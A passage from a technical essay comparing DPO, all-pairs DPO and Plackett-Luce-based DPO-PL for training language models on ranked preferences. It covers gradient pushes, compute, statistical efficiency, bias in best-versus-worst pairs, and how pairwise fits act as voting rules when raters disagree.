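The DPO-PL figures for equal rewards come from adding the two stages. In the first stage, each response has a probability of 1/3, so the winner gains 2/3 and the other two lose 1/3 each. In the second stage, the two remaining responses have a probability of 1/2 each, so the middle response gains 1/2 and the last loses 1/2. The middle response ends up with 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.167, and the last with −1/3 − 1/2, or −0.833.

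When the model has the order backwards, it gives the top, middle and last responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 in the first stage. The top response's total is 1 − 0.090, or 0.910. In the second stage, only the other two remain, and the model gives the middle response a probability of 0.269 and the last 0.731. The middle response's total over both stages is 1 − 0.245 − 0.269, or 0.486, and the last response's is −0.665 − 0.731, or −1.396.

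Best-versus-worst leaves the middle response out. All-pairs DPO includes it in one win and one loss, and the push is

$$\sigma(s_3-s_2)-\sigma(s_2-s_1).$$

This is zero whenever the middle response's reward is exactly halfway between the other two, as it is in both columns of the table. DPO-PL still pushes the middle response up, because it compares the top response with both of the others at once, and then the middle response with the last. The middle response is less likely to be picked first from three responses than from two, so ranking it below the top response pushes it down less than in pairwise DPO. Ranking it above the last response pushes it up by the same amount as in pairwise DPO.

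The zero in the all-pairs row therefore comes from the even spacing. If the implicit rewards are instead 0, 2 and 1, the model wrongly ranks the middle response first. All-pairs DPO then gives pushes of 1.612, −0.612 and −1, and DPO-PL gives 0.910, −0.396 and −0.514. Both methods push the middle response down because the model currently rates it too highly, even though the judge ranked it above the last one.

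The sizes in different rows are not directly comparable. The all-pairs row adds up three pairs, and the usual averaged loss would divide every figure in it by three. This constant factor has little effect with RMSprop, the optimizer Rafailov and colleagues used, because RMSprop rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. How each loss divides its push among the responses matters more.

The difference in how the two methods divide the push among responses grows with the length of the list. With eight responses and equal rewards, all-pairs DPO raises the top four and lowers the bottom four by matching amounts, with pushes ranging from 3.5 for the first response to −3.5 for the last. DPO-PL raises the top five, by amounts from 0.875 to 0.115, and lowers only the bottom three, by 0.218, 0.718 and 1.718. The last response receives about 65% of the downward push, compared with 44% under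 all-pairs DPO, because DPO-PL builds the ranking from the top and the last response loses at every stage. A model that built the ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly removing the worst response, would give pushes of 0.833, −0.167 and −0.667 to the first, second and third responses in a list of three.

These figures give the push on each implicit reward as if training could change it separately. In a language model, the responses share parameters, so an update that raises one response's probability may also change the probability of another whose own push is zero.

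### The cost for a list of eight

Nearly all the compute in DPO training goes to running the language model over the responses to score them. A list of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and each response appears in seven of them. If a developer stores the pairs as separate training examples, the model must score each response seven times, for a total of 56 scorings. DPO-PL scores each response once, for a total of eight.

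But all-pairs DPO also needs only eight scores if all the pairs from a list are in the same batch. The model scores each response once, and the training code computes the 28 differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues' published code allows this. It takes the log-probabilities for a batch of responses and two lists of positions that identify each pair's winner and loser, so one scored response can appear in many pairs. In their experiment on movie reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and made all six pairs from each set of four.

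| Method, list of eight | Responses scored | Terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs as separate examples | 56 | 28 |
| All pairs in one group | 8 | 28 |
| DPO-PL | 8 | 7 |

The reference model must score the same responses, but its scores never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Calculating 28 terms instead of seven adds negligible computation compared with running a language model even once. DPO-PL's sevenfold advantage over a wasteful implementation of all-pairs DPO therefore almost disappears when all-pairs DPO is implemented efficiently. Both DPO-PL and efficient all-pairs DPO have to process the whole list in one update, which takes more memory than processing a single pair.

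Developers also have to decide how much weight to give long rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs stops prompts with more responses from dominating. Without averaging, a ranking of nine responses would contribute 36 pairs and a ranking of four only six. The DPO-PL loss has no such average. When training starts, all $K$ responses have equal rewards and the loss is $\log K!$. This is 12.8 for nine responses and 3.2 for four, so the longer ranking starts with about four times the loss. A dataset with rankings of very different lengths might need a correction for this.

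### Why a ranking does not set an absolute scale

DPO-PL does not learn an absolute scale for rewards, even though it fits a whole list at once. As with pairs, adding a constant to every reward in a list multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the ranking's probability unchanged. For example, if weights of 4, 2 and 1 become 40, 20 and 10, the order A, B, C still has probability 40/70 × 20/30, or 0.381. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for rankings of any length. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so a reward of 2 for one prompt and 1 for another does not mean that the first response is better.

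The probability of a ranking depends on the gaps between rewards. Doubling every reward turns weights of 4, 2 and 1 into 16, 4 and 1, and raises the probability of the ranking A, B, C from 0.381 to 0.610. Pairwise probabilities also depend on these gaps, so a list-based model has no advantage in this respect. The same doubling raises the probability that A beats B from 2/3 to 4/5.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that adding a constant to every reward did not change the reward model's loss, so the developers added a bias that gave the labelers' demonstrations an average reward of zero before they began reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss would need the same adjustment, because that loss also leaves the constant undetermined.

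DPO's implicit rewards also have this problem. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this requirement selects a single constant for each prompt. But the sum covers every possible response, and a list of three or eight is a tiny part of it. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of 0.01 each. A trained model could give them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001. The order A, B, C has probability 0.381 in both cases, so the DPO-PL loss is identical, even though all three responses became much more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, where the probability they lost went to responses that no one ranked.

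The DPO loss on a pair sets only one condition on two probabilities. Asadi and colleagues consider this the root cause of the falling probabilities that several researchers have observed in DPO training. A ranking of K responses sets K − 1 conditions on K probabilities, which still leaves one degree of freedom. To fix the absolute level of the probabilities, a loss needs a separate target for each response. Liu and colleagues include one such loss in their comparison, the squared difference between each response's implicit reward and its label.

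## How much is lost by cutting rankings into pairs?

If judges' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, DPO-PL uses the correct formula for the probability of a ranking and all-pairs DPO doesn't. This is the most favorable case for DPO-PL, and it lets us calculate two of the four losses, those from discarding pairs and from ignoring dependence. The other two don't arise here. All the judges share the same underlying rewards, so their rankings differ only by chance, and the data contain only orders, so there are no score gaps to lose.

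### Both methods converge on the true rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies two ways of fitting a reward model to rankings. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a language model. Each prompt comes with K responses and one ranking of them, which follows the Plackett-Luce model. The first method chooses the feature weights that make the rankings most probable, as DPO-PL does with implicit rewards. The second splits each ranking into all its pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, as InstructGPT's developers did and as all-pairs DPO does.

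Both methods are consistent, meaning that their estimates approach the true rewards as the number of rankings $n$ grows. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 in the paper give upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The pairwise method works because the probability that one response ranks above another is the same under the Plackett-Luce model as under the Bradley-Terry model. The true rewards therefore minimize the expected value of each term in the pairwise loss, and so of their sum, even though the terms are dependent. Han and Xu prove a version of this result, showing that among models that treat the pairs as independent, the one closest to the true Plackett-Luce distribution in KL divergence has the true rewards.

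Ignoring the dependence does make the estimates less precise. Theorem 4.3 gives the distribution of the errors in large samples:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{ranking}}-\theta^*)\to N(0,\,I^{-1}),\qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}}-\theta^*)\to N(0,\,H^{-1}JH^{-1}).$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true feature weights and $I$ is the Fisher information in one ranking, which measures how sharply the ranking's probability responds to changes in those weights. $H$ is the curvature of the pairwise loss, and $J$ is the covariance of its gradient across rankings. If the pairs were independent, $J$ would equal $H$ and the second variance would reduce to $H^{-1}$. Maximum likelihood with the correct model has the smallest possible variance in large samples, so the full-ranking method is more efficient than the pairwise one.

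The upper bounds, however, favor splitting rankings into pairs. The bound for full rankings contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which is 16 for lists of four and 81 for lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose analysis rather than a real weakness of the method. Earlier work by Hajek and colleagues supports this explanation. They also proved a worse bound for full rankings than for all pairs, by a factor of almost three when the rewards are equal. But in their simulations with 1,024 items, the error of the full-ranking fit approached the theoretical minimum for an unbiased estimator as the number of rankings increased.

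Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both models. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full-ranking fit had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four. They plot these errors but do not report the size of the difference.

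### The size of the gap

When all K responses are equally good, every order is equally likely, and we can calculate the difference exactly. A step in Hajek and colleagues' proof of their lower bound gives the result for full rankings. The results for the other methods are our own unpublished calculations.

If $n$ judges rank the same K responses, the estimated gap between any two rewards has a variance of about $2V/n$, where $V$ depends on the method and is lower for more precise methods.

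For the full ranking, think of the judge's successive picks. A pick from $m$ equally good candidates provides $(m-1)/m$ units of Fisher information. The candidates fall from K to two over the course of the ranking, so the total is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\frac{m-1}{m}=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K.$$

This information divides equally among the K − 1 independent differences between the rewards of K responses, so each difference gets $(K-H_K)/(K-1)$, and $V$ is the reciprocal of that. For three responses, the two picks provide 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 units, so each difference gets 7/12 and $V$ is 12/7, or about 1.71.

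When each ranking is split into all its pairs, we can work out the error from the pushes described in the previous section. At equal rewards, the push on a response is $(K+1)/2$ minus its rank, which gives 1, 0 and −1 in a list of three. The fitted rewards are those at which the pushes from all the rankings cancel out. Their error therefore depends on how much the pushes vary by chance and how much they change when a reward changes.

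Take the difference between the pushes on A and B, which equals the difference between their ranks. In four of the six possible orders they are one place apart, and in the other two they are two places apart, so the variance is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4)/6 = 2. If the fitted gap between A and B widens by a small amount, the difference between their pushes falls by 3/4 of that amount. Dividing 2 by the square of 3/4 gives a variance of 32/9 per ranking for the estimated gap. $V$ is half of this, or 1.78. The same calculation for a list of any length gives

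$$V_{\text{all pairs}}=\frac{K(K+1)/12}{(K/4)^2}=\frac{4(K+1)}{3K}.$$

A method's efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by the method's own variance. For three responses, all-pairs DPO has an efficiency of 1.71/1.78, or 96%, so it needs about 4% more rankings than DPO-PL for the same precision.

| Method | V | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 8 | Limit for long lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
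| Full ranking (DPO-PL) | (K − 1)/(K − H_K) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 4(K + 1)/(3K) | 96% | 94% | 88% | 75% |
| All pairs, each weighted by 1/(K − winner's rank) | 1 + H_(K−1)/(K − 1) | 98% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| As many random pairs as possible with no response in common | 2(K − 1)/⌊K/2⌋ | 43% | 52% | 38% | 25% |
| Best-versus-rest | K | 57% | 39% | 17% | 0% |
| One random pair | 2(K − 1) | 43% | 26% | 9.5% | 0% |
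| Best-versus-worst | Biased unless all rewards are equal | – | – | – | – |

Ignoring the dependence therefore loses little efficiency at the list sizes developers use, while discarding pairs can lose a lot. Zhu and colleagues consider only short lists because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite advice to use no more than seven options. All-pairs DPO still has an efficiency of 89% for a list of seven.

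A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but fitting them as pairs gives only about as much information as 11 independent pair judgments, each from a different judge. Fitting the whole ranking raises this to about 12. The difference between 36 and 11 helps explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs, since a developer who counts pairs will overestimate how long the model can train on them.

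Best-versus-rest does poorly because its pairs show only which response came first. Its $V$ of K is the same as for a judge who names only a favorite. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, found a related problem in simulations where each judge ranked only the top few items in a list. Estimates for weak items were much less accurate than when the known positions were spread through the whole list, because weak items rarely reached the top.

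Using only pairs with no response in common avoids dependence, but the table shows that this is much worse than tolerating it. Hajek and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations, where they cut rankings of 1,024 items into smaller and smaller lists with no items in common. By the time only pairs remained, the mean squared error had grown about fourfold with equal rewards, which matches the 25% in the table, and about sixfold with rewards spread between −2 and 2.

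Real responses are not equally good, but the loss stays small even when they differ greatly in quality, at least for lists of three. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, all-pairs DPO has an efficiency of 99% for the gap between A and B, 96% for A and C, and 93% for B and C. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the figures are almost 100%, 96% and 93%.

### False precision

Treating pairs as independent affects the apparent precision of the estimates more than the estimates themselves. Calculating the variance under this assumption gives $V = 4/K$, which is too small by a factor of $(K+1)/3$.

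For example, suppose 100 judges rank the same nine equally good responses. The estimated gap between two rewards has a standard error of 0.172 with all-pairs DPO and 0.161 with DPO-PL. The all-pairs estimate is nearly as precise as it could be, but the formula that treats pairs as independent gives it a standard error of 0.094, which makes it look almost twice as precise as it is.

DPO training never calculates a standard error, so this mistake doesn't affect the trained model directly. It does matter for methods that use uncertainty to make decisions, such as the one Zhu and colleagues propose, which penalizes the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. They construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, no matter how many pairwise comparisons are available. With the penalty,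 the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A pair is a ranking of two responses, so a model fitted to rankings can fail in the same way. A developer who applied this method to split rankings and used the independence formula would set the penalty too low.

The full-ranking fit is fast, but correct standard errors are harder to obtain for it. Han and Xu's formula for the fit's variance sums over the possible orders of each list. A race with 14 entrants, the most in their horse-racing data, has about 87 billion possible orders, so they did not use the full-ranking fit on that data.

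### The bias in best-versus-worst pairs

When judges rank the complete list, every method in the table except best-versus-worst is consistent, even if inefficient. Best-versus-worst exaggerates the stronger response's advantage, as the earlier example with weights of 14, 5 and 1 showed, and more data does not correct this.

If responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1. Pairing only the best and worst response in each ranking compares A with C only when the order is A, B, C (probability 8/21) or C, B, A (probability 1/21), so the odds become 8 to 1. The odds of A beating B and of B beating C are also too high.

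| Pair | True odds | Odds in best-versus-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| A over C | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| B over C | 2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The Bradley-Terry model fits these odds perfectly, with weights of 8, 2.4 and 1, so a developer could not detect the bias from the pairs. The three responses are still in the correct order, but every gap between their rewards is too large.

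The bias grows with the length of the list. If the responses are close in quality, best-versus-worst pairs multiply every reward gap by about $H_{K-1}$, which is 1.5 for lists of three, 1.83 for lists of four and 2.59 for lists of eight. In DPO, a higher $\beta$ can offset most of this bias, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect on the trained model as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Developers usually choose $\beta$ by trial and error, so those who settle on a higher value for best-versus-worst pairs may be correcting most of the bias without knowing it.

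After this correction, best-versus-worst pairs are much more informative than random pairs. For nearly equal responses, their efficiency is 96% for lists of three, 88% for four and 64% for eight, compared with 43%, 26% and 9.5% for one random pair. If the best-versus-worst pair from a list of eight is A over H, then A must also have beaten the other six responses, and H must have lost to them. The loss function doesn't include those twelve comparisons, but they determine which pair enters the dataset. Best-versus-worst training also scores only two responses per prompt, however long the list was.

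When the responses differ more in quality, changing $\beta$ can't remove the bias completely. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the reward gap is 1.74 times too large between A and B and 1.26 times too large between B and C, so no single value of $\beta$ can correct both.

### Which pairs are safe to use

These results follow from a general rule that Khetan and Oh credit to Azari Soufiani and colleagues. A method that pairs a response with any lower-ranked response must pair it with all of them and weight those pairs equally, or its estimates are generally inconsistent. All-pairs DPO follows the rule on complete rankings, and so does best-versus-rest. Best-versus-worst breaks it by pairing the top response with only one of those below. Keeping only the top two responses also breaks it, which explains the distortion that Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues found.

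All-pairs DPO can give biased estimates when judges give only part of a ranking. Suppose each judge sees responses A, B and C, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and names only the best one. A developer can make two pairs from each judgment, with the named response as the winner in both. Judges name A 57% of the time and C 14% of the time, so the pairs show A beating C with the correct odds of 4 to 1. If judges instead name only the worst response, they name C 61% of the time and A 10% of the time, and the resulting pairs put the odds at 5.8 to 1. This estimate is biased even though every pair matches a judge's preferences and the developer has kept every pair that the judgments allow.

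The two cases differ because the Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. A response's chance of coming first is proportional to its weight, but its chance of coming last depends on the other weights in a more complicated way.

To avoid the bias, Khetan and Oh look for responses whose position is completely known, meaning that the data place every other response either above or below them. They pair each of these responses with everything below it and discard all other pairs. In their example with six items, a judge prefers a to b and d, b to c, c and d to e, and e to f, which implies 13 pairs. Only a and e have known positions with something below them, so the method keeps the five pairs that a wins and the one in which e beats f. It discards the judge's stated preference for b over c because the data don't show whether b ranks above or below d.

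The same would apply to a dataset in which raters pick the best and worst of four responses. If they choose A as best and D as worst, this gives five pairs, because A beats the other three and B and C each beat D. Only the three pairs that A wins are safe to use.

However, an inconsistent method can be the better choice for a small dataset. In one of Khetan and Oh's simulations, estimates from randomly chosen pairs had lower error than the consistent method's estimates when there were few rankings, because they varied less. Their bias became the larger problem as the number of rankings grew.

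### Better weights for the pairs

The rule allows different winners to have different weights, which leaves room to improve on ordinary all-pairs DPO. Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each pair by $1/(K-i)$, where $i$ is the winner's rank. Applied to DPO, this gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{K}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)\right].$$

In a ranking of four responses, the top response's three pairs get a weight of 1/3 each, the second response's two pairs get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1, so each winner's pairs have a total weight of 1. If every pair had the same weight, the top response's pairs would have three times the total weight of the third's. The new weighting makes the loss resemble DPO-PL's, which has one term for each stage of the ranking.

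In Khetan and Oh's tests on simulated rankings of the top few items from lists of 128, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the full Plackett-Luce fit and more accurate than equally weighted pairs. For complete lists of equally good responses, the weighted pairs are at least 97% efficient at the list sizes in the table above. Changing the weights in existing pairwise code could recover about half of the small loss in lists of four and about three-quarters of it in lists of eight.

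There is no computational reason to split complete rankings into pairs instead of using DPO-PL, since both methods take little compute. Pairs do save computation for some partial rankings. If a judge reveals only which item came tenth, for example, the exact likelihood must account for all 362,880 possible orders of the nine items above it, while the pairwise loss needs only the pairs between the tenth item and those below it.

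Weights also matter when lists differ in length. In another of Khetan and Oh's simulations, 1,024 judges ranked their top eight items from lists of 128, while 81,920 judges chose their favorite from shorter lists. When the shorter lists had only two items, weighting every pair equally produced about ten times the mean squared error of the recommended weights. The thousands of pairs from the long lists outweighed the judgments from the short ones.

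The lists in preference datasets vary much less in length than this. InstructGPT's, for example, had between four and nine responses. If all the responses are equally good, the most precise way to combine such lists is to weight each pair by $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of responses in its list. A list of nine then counts three times as much as a list of four. Adding up the pairs without weights makes the longer list count six times as much. Averaging over the pairs in each list, as InstructGPT's developers did, counts the two lists equally, which gives the longer one too little influence.

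### One ranking per prompt

These results assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct, which is doubtful for human judges. Khetan and Oh tested several methods on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten types of sushi. They used each method to produce one overall order, then measured its average correlation with the individual rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The full Plackett-Luce fit scored 0.309, and the Borda count, which orders items by their total number of wins, scored 0.315. When everyone ranks the same items, an equally weighted all-pairs fit produces the same order as the Borda count, so it would also have scored 0.315. The difference is tiny, and neither method is designed to maximize this measure, but fitting the whole ranking had no visible advantage on these data.

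A more serious objection is that the calculations assume many rankings of the same responses, while most preference datasets have only one ranking for each list. If a model could set the reward of every response separately, neither method would have a finite estimate from one ranking, because both losses would keep falling toward zero as the gaps between the rewards grew.

Zhu and colleagues' theory allows a single ranking per prompt. Different prompts can inform each other because they share the same feature weights, and the simulation had only three. A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, but it has billions of them, usually far more than the number of rankings, so results for large samples may not hold. The length of training and how strongly $\beta$ keeps the model close to its reference may affect the learned rewards more than a few percent difference in efficiency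 would. Comparing DPO and DPO-PL therefore requires experiments with trained models.

The theory applies even less when a reward model ranks the responses. Most reward models are deterministic, so one that ranks A above B and B above C will do so every time. The true probability of that order is 1, which no finite set of weights can produce in either the Plackett-Luce or the Bradley-Terry model. The 6% advantage of DPO-PL over all-pairs DPO for lists of four comes entirely from handling random variation between rankings better, and a deterministic reward model produces none. Discarding pairs still loses information with these labels, because best-versus-worst pairing leaves B out of training.

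## What do pairs hide when raters disagree?

The efficiency figures for DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO are based on the assumption that all raters share the same underlying rewards. If raters want different things, there is a third loss, because pair frequencies may not show how opinions are divided.

### Two populations that look the same in pairs

Suppose many people rank responses A, B and C. In a scattered population, all six orders are equally common. In a split population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A.

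| | Scattered | Split |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 50% each | 50% each |
| B comes first | 33% | 0% |
| B comes last | 33% | 0% |

A method that sees only pair frequencies must give the same answer for both populations. This includes all-pairs DPO, even when the developer has the complete rankings, because its loss depends only on how often each response is ranked above each other response. Other populations with the same pair frequencies are more extreme than these two. For example, if half the people rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair is again at 50%, and B comes first half the time.

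Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) note in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* that different distributions over rankings can have identical pair probabilities, but not if both follow the Plackett-Luce model. This ambiguity therefore could not arise under one shared reward. Real populations may not follow the model, however, since the same paper found statistically significant differences in a survey of sushi preferences between groups defined by age, gender and region.

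### What DPO-PL does with a split population

DPO-PL sees whole rankings, so it might be expected to do better. In the split population A and C are mirror images, so the best fit gives them equal weights. Set both to 1 and call B's weight $b$. Each of the two observed orders then has probability

$$\frac{1}{2+b}\times\frac{b}{1+b}.$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{b}=\frac{1}{2+b}+\frac{1}{1+b},$$

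which simplifies to $b^2=2$. B's weight is $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, and the fitted model expects B to come first 41% of the time and A and C 29% each. In fact nobody ranks B first. The fit is also poor: each observed order gets a probability of 0.172, barely above the 0.167 that equal weights would give it, when the true figure is 0.5.

A low $\beta$ magnifies the mistake. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses and the reference model gives them equal probabilities. With $\beta=1$, the trained model produces B 41% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the value *Jais 2* uses, each weight is raised to the tenth power. B's weight becomes 32, and the model produces B 94% of the time.

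At equal rewards, DPO-PL favors B because it pushes the last response down more than it pushes the first one up, and B is never last. The pushes on the first, second and third responses are 0.667, 0.167 and −0.833. B is always second, so every ranking pushes it up by 0.167. A is first half the time and last half the time, so its average push is −0.083. Under all-pairs DPO, A's pushes of 1 and −1 cancel, and B's push is zero.

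This asymmetry comes from the model, not the raters. Reversing every ranking leaves the split population unchanged, so a model that builds rankings from the bottom, by repeatedly removing the worst response, makes B the most likely to be removed first. With the same data, B comes out best if the model starts from the top and worst if it starts from the bottom.

| Method | B's weight in the split population (A and C have 1) |
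|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 1 |
| Full ranking (DPO-PL) | 1.41 |
| All pairs, each weighted by 1/(K − winner's rank) | 2 |
| Ranking built from the bottom | 0.71 |
| Best-versus-rest | Falls toward 0 |
| Best-versus-worst | No pairs include B |

In the scattered population, all these methods give equal weights. So DPO-PL gives different results for the populations, but it can't represent how they differ because it has only one reward per response. When the population is divided, it favors a compromise response and rates it too highly.

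A developer might want a compromise response, but whether it is a good choice depends on how strongly users feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO puts it first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Fitting Plackett-Luce to the same users' full rankings makes it worse, raising the medium summary's weight from 1.01 to 1.16 (with the other two at 1).

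Most datasets have only one ranking per list, so a split like this wouldn't be visible in any single list. But a language model generalizes across prompts, so if half the raters reward length and half punish it, DPO-PL will tend to favor medium-length answers throughout.

### Pairwise training as a voting rule

Fitting one reward to raters who disagree combines their preferences as a voting rule would, and for pairwise training that rule is the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this count, which is the average probability of beating another response. This is because the fit matches expected ranks to observed ranks, as Han and Xu described, even when raters disagree.

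The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the judgments but isn't available to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and the instructions the rater received. For example, Anthropic's dialogue data combine comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, so one person could give opposite answers in the two parts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO with unevenly sampled responses, where DPO's favorite can depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. In one of their examples, one type of user gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes DPO's favorite from the second response to the first.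 More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

They also estimated rewards for groups of respondents from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136. They simulated these comparisons from the estimated rewards, so the figures show how fragile the order could be in a real population but don't measure how often DPO training has gone wrong.

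What is lost by splitting rankings into pairs depends on the voting rule a developer would want. Pair counts are enough for Borda and for rules based on head-to-head majorities, such as the Tideman variant that merged OpenAssistant's rankings. They are not enough for plurality, which counts first places, or instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places.

| Order | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
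|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 26 | 46 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 34 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 30 |

In both panels, B beats A by 54 to 46, and A and B each beat C by 70 to 30. B wins the Borda count both times. In the first panel, B also has the most first places (44) and wins the instant runoff. In the second, B has the fewest first places (24) and is eliminated in the first round of the runoff, and A wins under both plurality and instant runoff.

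Slightly longer lists would not solve this. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) proves that no number of questions is enough to compute plurality if each question leaves out at least one candidate. It proves a similar result for single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one winner.

Best-versus-rest pairs are an exception because they record only which response came first, so the fitted weights are proportional to how often each response ranks first. A developer who trains on them is using plurality, probably without having chosen it. This doesn't make plurality better than Borda, and a developer who is content with Borda loses nothing here by using all pairs.

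### Models with more than one reward

To represent a split, a model needs at least two sets of rewards. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models assumes $k$ groups, where group $c$ makes up a share $\alpha_c$ of the population and has its own weights:

$$P(\text{ranking})=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\alpha_c\,P_{\text{PL}}\big(\text{ranking}\mid w^{(c)}\big).$$

If one group has weights of 100, 10 and 1 for A, B and C, and another group of equal size has weights of 1, 10 and 100, then 82% of the probability falls on the two orders in the split population, A > B > C and C > B > A. More extreme weights would bring this share as close to 100% as we like.

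The data can reveal the groups only if the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always predict different data, apart from swapping the groups' labels. With two groups and four responses, the model has seven unknowns: three reward gaps for each group and one group's share. The six pair frequencies cannot determine all seven, while full rankings of the four responses provide 23 free numbers.

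Having at least as many ranking probabilities as unknown parameters doesn't guarantee that the groups can be recovered. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that $k$ groups are not identifiable from rankings of $m$ responses when $m\le 2k-1$. The proof takes $2k$ different sets of weights and finds $k$ positive and $k$ negative multipliers that make the weighted sum of their probabilities zero for every ranking. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures of $k$ groups that assign the same probability to every ranking.

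Under this rule, rankings of three items can't identify two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that rankings of four are enough, as are some partial rankings, such as each rater's top three in order. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) also shows that two groups can be identified with at least four items, leaving aside exceptional parameter values. Under the same rule, *UltraFeedback*'s lists of four could identify at most two groups in general, and InstructGPT's longest lists, with nine responses, at most four.

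A failure of identifiability means only that some mixtures are indistinguishable. Rankings of three are enough to tell the split population from the scattered one. Zhao and Xia mention earlier work by Oh and Shah, who found conditions under which pairs suffice.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where rankings of three responses fail to distinguish two groups of raters. In the first group, half the raters rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second group, C and D are swapped, so half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Every ranking of two or three responses is as common in one group as in the other, because only a ranking of all four shows whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

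They then applied mixtures to language models, giving each group its own adapter (a small set of added parameters) and DPO rewards. In a test on artificial data with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and three or four groups of raters, training on pairs sorted raters into groups no better than random guessing, while training on longer rankings recovered the groups. On *UltraFeedback* and a dataset called PERSONA, their method improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2%. The baselines included single Plackett-Luce models and mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, so these averages don't isolate the benefit of longer lists. The groups in *UltraFeedback* were also GPT-4's scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than people. These criteria can rank the same four responses differently.

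The way Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings is harder to accept. They generate extra responses with the base model and place them all below the ranked ones, without consulting raters. They checked this on *UltraFeedback* with trained ranking models, which scored over 81% of the extra responses below the existing ones. Their identifiability proof covers rankings in which any response could reach the top places, but the generated responses never do in the training data. The added identifying power seems to come from assuming that the new responses are worse, not from the raters' judgments.

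### Choosing from three responses

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) conclude more optimistically that having each rater pick a favorite from three responses is enough to recover how tastes are distributed in the population. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but they give each rater a personal set of weights, which represents that rater's tastes.

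Their Lemma 4.1 shows that one pair per rater cannot do this, even with infinitely many raters. Suppose half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If the first half prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(z)$, the second half does so with probability $\sigma(-z)$, so the average is 50% for every pair of responses, however strong the preferences are.

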